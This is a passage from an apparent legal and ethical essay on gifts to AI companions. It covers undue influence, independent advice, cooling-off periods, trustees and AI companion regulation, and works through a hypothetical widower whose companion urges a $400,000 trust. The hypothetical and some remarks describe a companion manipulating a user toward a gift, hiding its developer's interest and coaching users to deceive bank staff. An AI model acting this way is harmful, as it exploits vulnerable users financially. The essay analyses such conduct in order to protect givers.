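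Some self-binding deserves more respect. A recovering gambler might ask an AI to hold his wages for 90 days and refuse to release more than £30 a day, even if he begs. He gives up some choices to regain control of his life, and he gets them all back when the 90 days end. Mill mentions Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that engagements involving personal services should bind people only for a limited time, and a similar limit seems sensible here. If the gambler asked for ten years instead, he would be deciding for a future self whose circumstances he could hardly foresee.

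An arrangement that Ruth is formally free to end can also be nearly permanent in practice. After eight years, she may not remember how to pay a bill, and whenever she thinks of stopping, Theo may be able to argue against it better than anyone she knows. By Mill's reasoning, her staying with Theo is evidence of her consent only if she could realistically have left.

To judge whether she was still consenting, an examiner can look at what happened when she disagreed with Theo. If she had overruled it about a holiday or a new boiler and it had done as she asked, that would be good evidence of consent. If she had never overruled it, the examiner could check whether she knew about its main decisions and whether she could have cancelled its access without going through it. The age of her instructions also matters, especially for medical treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites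 a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

If her consent did lapse, that is a reason to end Theo's authority from then on and to examine the decisions it made afterwards, but not to cancel what it did while she still agreed. The examiner should not assume that her consent lapsed just because she stopped checking. Many people never read their pension statements but would still object to losing control of their pensions.

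## Safeguards before a gift, and a worked case

Courts usually examine a gift years after the giver made it, when she may be dead and the chat logs lost. She can make the courts' work much easier by taking some precautions before the gift, and these also give her a chance to change her mind.

Safeguards also take time and money and reduce the giver's privacy, and they do little for someone who is giving freely. A person sending a developer $50 should not need a solicitor. The steps below suit gifts large enough to affect how the giver lives, and she would take them roughly in this order.

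### Independent advice

A woman who is about to give £200,000 to her companion's developer should first talk to somebody who gains nothing from it. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls described the least that a solicitor should cover with a wife who is mortgaging her home for her husband's business, and the rest of the House of Lords agreed with him. Adapted to a gift, his core minimum would require the solicitor to:

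- explain the documents and what they will do to her life, including that she may never get the money back
- discuss how serious the risk is, which means going through what she owns and what she would live on
- tell her clearly that she has a choice and that it is hers alone
- ask whether she wants to go ahead, or would prefer him to negotiate, perhaps for a smaller sum or a right to withdraw

Nicholls wanted this done face to face, in plain language and without the husband. The solicitor should start by explaining that the bank may later use his advice to argue that nobody overbore her. He should also get the financial facts from the bank and, if the bank withholds them, refuse to confirm that he has advised her. For a companion, those facts would include what it costs to run, when the developer plans to retire its model and who owns the trustee.

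The solicitor does not have to approve of the gift, which protects a giver whose solicitor thinks AI companions are absurd. Nicholls quoted an earlier judge who said that independent advice does not mean "independent and competent approval". The solicitor should refuse to act only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging the client.

The core minimum may not protect a developer as well as it protects a bank. Nicholls designed it for lenders, who had not influenced the wife themselves. A developer whose companion suggested the gift is closer to the husband's position, so a court would still ask whether the advice freed the giver from the companion's influence. A solicitor who has read some of the logs and asked where the idea came from can help to answer that, but reading the trust deed alone isn't enough.

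To get good advice, a giver who is acting freely must pay a solicitor and bear some embarrassment. Nicholls allowed the wife's solicitor to act for the husband too, partly to keep fees down, but a giver would be unwise to save money by using a lawyer whom the developer recommends. Even paid advice may be poor. Nicholls called the quality of the advice "the most disturbing feature" of some of the appeals, and blamed solicitors who had treated the job as a formality.

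He also gave banks a procedure that developers could copy. The bank writes to the wife directly, explains why it wants a solicitor involved, asks her to choose one and waits for her own reply. A developer could do this by post, because a reply that the companion helped write would prove little.

### Whether a second AI can advise

Someone who can't afford a solicitor may ask another chatbot instead. It would be patient and nearly free, and it could read four years of logs in minutes, which a solicitor is unlikely to do.

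Whether the second assistant is independent depends partly on who made it. The companion's developer might also sell it, or both products might run on the same model. Even an unconnected assistant may agree too readily with the person asking, and if it disagrees, she can reword the question until it agrees. It may also not be neutral about giving money to AI systems, because the company that trained it has an interest in how people regard AI.

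A client can also sue a negligent solicitor, as Nicholls pointed out. A chatbot has no professional duties or insurance, and its maker's terms of service probably disclaim responsibility for its advice.

A court might therefore accept a second AI's advice as evidence of what the giver knew, but it would be much weaker evidence that she gave freely. The best time to consult a second AI is before she sees the solicitor. She could give the logs to a system from a different company, ask it to find every mention of money and make the strongest case against the gift, and take the results to the meeting.

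### A private interview

The solicitor should see the giver alone, as a certificate provider would, with her phone, earbuds and smart speaker in another room. He can ask what she thinks will happen if she doesn't make the gift, and whether anyone has suggested what she should say. The interview takes about an hour, and a woman who has run a business for forty years may find the questions insulting.

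Bank staff probably have the most experience of questioning people who want to send money to someone they love. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, reviewed how they handled romance fraud and found that victims had often lied to staff about what a payment was for, sometimes because the fraudster had told them what to say. A companion could coach its user too. The user might also lie because she expects people to laugh at her, so a solicitor who catches her in a lie should ask why before concluding that someone is controlling her.

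Training seems to help the questioners. In a six-month evaluation of a course that the American charity AARP offers to bank staff, researchers at Virginia Tech found that trained staff saved customers about 16 times as much money as untrained staff. The result doesn't show how many customers had good reasons for the payments that staff held up.

### Time away and a waiting period

A waiting period postpones the gift, but the giver may go on talking to the companion every night. Time away from the companion removes its influence for a while, so it is a better test of whether the wish to give is settled.

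The closest experiment on time away concerns Facebook. Before the 2018 American elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid a random group of users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Some weeks afterwards, they were using the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group, and they valued it less. A month away can therefore change how much people want something they use every day. But few people love Facebook as they love a companion, and the effect of time away from a companion might be smaller or larger.

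A break can be hard on the giver. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) puts the average Character.AI user's conversation time at 93 minutes a day, so two months away would leave that user with about 93 hours to fill. Someone who relies on a companion to get through suicidal nights should not give it up abruptly to satisfy whoever later judges the gift. A break also fails if the app keeps notifying the giver that the companion misses her, so she should turn off notifications or delete the app after saving her data.

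Evidence on waiting is better for impulsive acts. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) estimated that American laws requiring people to wait a few days for a handgun reduce gun homicides by about 17%. A right to cancel afterwards appears to do less. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers whose customers had three days to cancel, and the sellers reported that customers rarely did. So the delay should come before the payment. A delay of a few days might stop a gift that someone makes in a panic on the night of an update, but it would do little about a wish that has grown over four years. Three months seems a reasonable minimum for a life-changing gift, although no research supports that exact figure.

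Banks and stockbrokers can delay payments themselves. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. American stockbrokers who reasonably believe that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over can hold a payment for 15 business days, and for up to 55 with extensions. Staff who can't believe that anyone would freely give money to an AI may use these powers too readily.

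A dying giver can't wait three months. She could record a private interview instead, and a court should not count the lack of a wait against her. A developer may also set a deadline by announcing that it will retire a model on Friday. In that case, the giver should, if she can, pay only enough to keep the companion running while she decides.

### Logs, instalments and the trustee

The giver should copy the chat logs before her first meeting with the solicitor and again on the day of the gift. The logs may show who first mentioned money, and a company can lose them or go bankrupt. Keeping copies puts her privacy at risk, because her children may one day read four years of her intimate conversations. She can reduce this risk by leaving a sealed copy with her solicitor and stating who may open it. She should also ask the developer for its hidden instructions to the companion, though it may refuse.

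Paying in stages limits a giver's loss if the gift was a mistake. Someone who wants to give $400,000 could pay $80,000 a year for five years, and if she changes her mind after the first payment, she has lost only $80,000. Each payment also gives her a reason to reconsider. This does not work if she signs a binding pledge, or if the companion thanks her so warmly each year that stopping would feel like a betrayal. Someone giving voluntarily may die before the last payment, so she should specify in her will whether the rest should still be paid. There seems to be no research on whether staged giving prevents regret.

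Finally, a giver who uses a trust should choose a trustee with no link to the developer. An affiliate has little reason to ask whether the developer's price is fair, or to complain when the service gets worse. A professional trustee who charges 1% a year would cost $4,000 a year on a $400,000 trust, which may be far more than the companion costs. Many professionals also won't accept a small trust. A friend would be cheaper but might die or lose interest. Even a good trustee has limited bargaining power if only one company can run the companion. Trusts for AI companions are too new to have a record, so the case for independence rests mostly on the courts' long experience of trustees with conflicts of interest.

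### What the law requires of companies

None of the main rules on AI companions requires a company to take these steps before accepting a gift, though some of the rules could still help a giver.

California's SB 243 and New York's companion law mostly concern disclosure and suicide. According to Baker McKenzie, California requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was, and to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, they must also report annually how often they refer users to crisis services. New York requires similar protocols and periodic reminders that the user is not talking to a human. In California, people injured by a breach of the statute can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But these laws would not help a man who has always known that his companion is software.

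Labels may not protect people even when they believe them. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policy, and told some of them that an AI or a human expert had written the text. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of the people who saw one believed it. The pattern goes back to the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that replied to people with open-ended questions. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately, though she knew what it was.

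A giver needs to know who gains from her gift, including the developer, but knowing may not be enough to protect her. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and people did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

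The European Union goes further in Article 5 of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, which bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which can be financial. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Grief is not on that list, so a bereaved man of 45 might have to rely on the first ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Article 5 doesn't itself cancel a gift.

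Goutbeek expects such rules to be hard to enforce, because the harm happens in private conversations and affects some users more than others. He proposes independent ratings of companions, modelled on European crash tests for cars. A solicitor could also use these ratings, and read the logs more carefully if a client's companion had a poor rating for clinginess.

China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, come closest to regulating gifts. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the final text, lists several duties for companies whose AI services offer continuing emotional interaction. They must not:

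- flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer
- use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests
- keep a conversation going to stop users from leaving

They must let users copy their chat logs, remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and give older people prominent warnings about risks. If a company finds that a user is suffering or about to suffer a major property loss, it must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

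Someone giving away most of her savings is arguably about to suffer such a loss. The duty could save her from an extracted gift, but it could also lead the company to report a freely chosen gift to the son who hoped to inherit. It would be better if she could name an emergency contact who gains nothing either way.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the usual maximum fine at about $15,000, or under 4% of a $400,000 gift, though regulators can also order a company to stop the service. The firm thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

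Chinese scholars have debated whom such rules should protect. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of China's rules with the laws of California and New York. According to 辛, the American laws leave users to make their own choices and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable from the start. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the final rules classify vulnerable people too crudely and should also consider their mental state. That seems right for gifts, since a recently widowed man of 50 may need more protection than a contented woman of 80.

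Figueroa suggests a simpler rule for advertising, a ban on undisclosed promotion inside intimate conversations. His examples of harm from companions include a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. If legislators extended the idea to gifts, a developer could ask for money on its website but not through the companion. A regulator could easily check compliance by searching the logs. But the rule would also have silenced Ada, who told the retired nurse the truth and advised her to see a solicitor. A narrower version might allow a companion to answer questions about its upkeep but forbid it to raise the subject.

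### What developers have promised

Some developers have published their own rules. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, prohibits Claude from influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Businesses that build products on Claude may not have it use false urgency, emotional exploitation or threats against their users. Claude is also expected to consider whether a person would endorse relying on it if they thought about it, and is encouraged to help people who rely on it for emotional support find other support as well.

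OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026, organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage saying that a model may help a user reflect on a choice, but must not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So a companion should not steer a man towards a donation because it predicts that he would want to make it after more thought.

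OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes an older, blunter commitment that the company will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines have not changed. The company also tests for dependence, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a benchmark for emotional reliance.

These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI has admitted that its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). A developer therefore can't use its rules to prove that its companion behaved well. The rules may be more useful to someone challenging the gift, because a judge deciding what a reasonable company would have prevented can start with what leading companies have promised to prevent.

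### A widower's $400,000 trust

Suppose Russell is a 72-year-old widower and retired electrician in Sacramento. He has $600,000, a pension that covers his rent, and a daughter in Tucson. For four years he has talked every night to Nell, an AI companion, and he asks it about everything from his blood pressure to his taxes.

In March, Nell's developer announces that it will retire the model in September to save money. Two days later Nell writes that a trust could keep it running, sends Russell a link to an online form and tells him whom to name as trustee. Nine days after that, without consulting anyone, Russell puts $400,000 into a trust he can't revoke. The trustee and the developer have the same owner, which Russell doesn't know, and the trustee can pay the developer whatever price the two companies agree on. The developer's records show that keeping the old model running for one user costs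 about $100 a month. Anything left when the trust ends will go to Russell's daughter. He dies two years later, and his daughter, as his executor, sues to recover the money.

The affiliate holds the money, and the developer can collect it through fees. Nell owns nothing, though it will keep running. We assume that a trust for this purpose is lawful in itself.

Russell had mental capacity. He knew what he owned and who his daughter was, and no doctor had found anything wrong with him. He thought Nell might have feelings, and nobody can show that this is false.

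The companies would have trouble defending the trust against a claim of undue influence. Russell relied on Nell's advice, Nell took an active part in setting up the trust, and $400,000 would cover 333 years of running costs. A court that treats Nell's messages as the developer's would probably presume undue influence, and the companies would have to prove that Russell acted freely. They have little evidence of that, because he had no adviser and signed eleven days after the announcement. Their position could be even worse if Nell had also written the trust deed, because California conclusively presumes undue influence when the person who drafts a document receives a gift under it, unless an independent lawyer has reviewed it or another exception applies.

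His love for Nell doesn't count against him. His fear of losing Nell was also reasonable, because the retirement was real and money could prevent it.

The developer's records may show how much the suggestion mattered. Suppose the developer sent the link to half its users, and 9 in 10,000 of them set up a large trust, compared with 2 in 10,000 of the rest. The chance that the link made the difference for Russell would then be (9 − 2) / 9, or about 78%. Nell recommended a trustee without revealing that Nell's developer would gain, which counts as manipulation on the hidden-influence account. That is a better objection than the link's effect on Russell, which doesn't make the link improper.

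Nobody threatened Russell, because the developer was retiring the model to save money and would have done so anyway. But an arrangement that lets the developer charge any price for a $100 service looks exploitative. If Russell's messages show that he believed the trustee was independent, his daughter could also argue that he made the gift because of a mistaken belief.

The wish to look after Nell may well have been his own. He had paid to keep a companion alive before, when he spent $9,000 on surgery for his late wife's elderly dog. But by setting up the trust he also gave up authority, and he probably did not understand how much. He could not replace the trustee or question its payments.

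The court would probably set the trust aside. The daughter could still honour what her father wanted by agreeing to leave $25,200, enough to run Nell for 21 years.

### Changing one fact at a time

In each row below, everything else about Russell's case stays the same.

| The change | What improves | What is still wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustee is a bank with no link to the developer | The developer can't set its own price | Nell suggested the trust, and he had no advice | Probably stands |
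| His own lawyer covers the core minimum first | He learns what Nell costs and who owns the trustee | The developer's affiliate still controls the money | Depends on his reasons |
| He spends three months without Nell before signing | The wish has lasted without Nell's influence | He still doesn't know the cost or who owns the trustee | Probably fails |
| He gives $20,000 | He keeps almost 97% of his money | Nell still hid the developer's interest | Almost certainly stands |

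The independent trustee helps so much because it makes the gift much smaller in practice. A bank that pays $100 a month would send the developer about $25,000 over 21 years. Even after the bank's fees, most of the $400,000 would eventually reach the daughter, so her main complaint would be the delay. Because the developer would no longer gain much, the daughter would probably have to prove undue influence without the help of a presumption.

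Legal advice has a less certain effect. Once Russell's lawyer has told him that $25,000 would be enough, he needs a reason to give $400,000 anyway. He might say that he wants to help the developer preserve other people's companions, and that his daughter earns more than he ever did. A court should respect those reasons, even if the lawyer thought them foolish. If Russell could only repeat Nell's phrases, the advice would show that he understood the gift but not that he was free of Nell's influence.

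Three months apart would be good evidence that he was not acting out of panic or dependence, but he would understand no better what he was giving up. An hour with a lawyer during that time would make the gift much safer.

The $20,000 gift would pay for almost 17 years of Nell, until he was 88. Affection explains a gift of that size, as it explains what he spent on the dog. If he had used his own lawyer, an independent trustee and the three months together, even the $400,000 trust would very likely stand.

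### A philanthropist with no companion

Russell's case contrasts with that of a 58-year-old woman who sold a software company and has $40 million. She has never used an AI companion. She spends a year reading Shulman and Bostrom's papers and their critics, then gives $2 million, or 5% of her wealth, to a university fund for research on the welfare of digital minds.

A court would have almost nothing to investigate. The donor knows who receives the money, has not relied on the fund for advice, and can easily afford the gift. She would not have given without reading the arguments, but she had a year to look for mistakes in them. She will have given the money freely even if the arguments turn out to be wrong.

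Five percent of Russell's money is $30,000, enough to run Nell for 25 years. If he gave that after taking advice and seeing the price, his choice would deserve as much respect as the philanthropist's, even if she seems thoughtful and he seems lonely. The difference that should matter to a court is that Russell got his advice from a product whose maker stood to gain. If the philanthropist's reading list had come from an AI assistant whose developer ran the fund, a court would have reason to look at her logs too.
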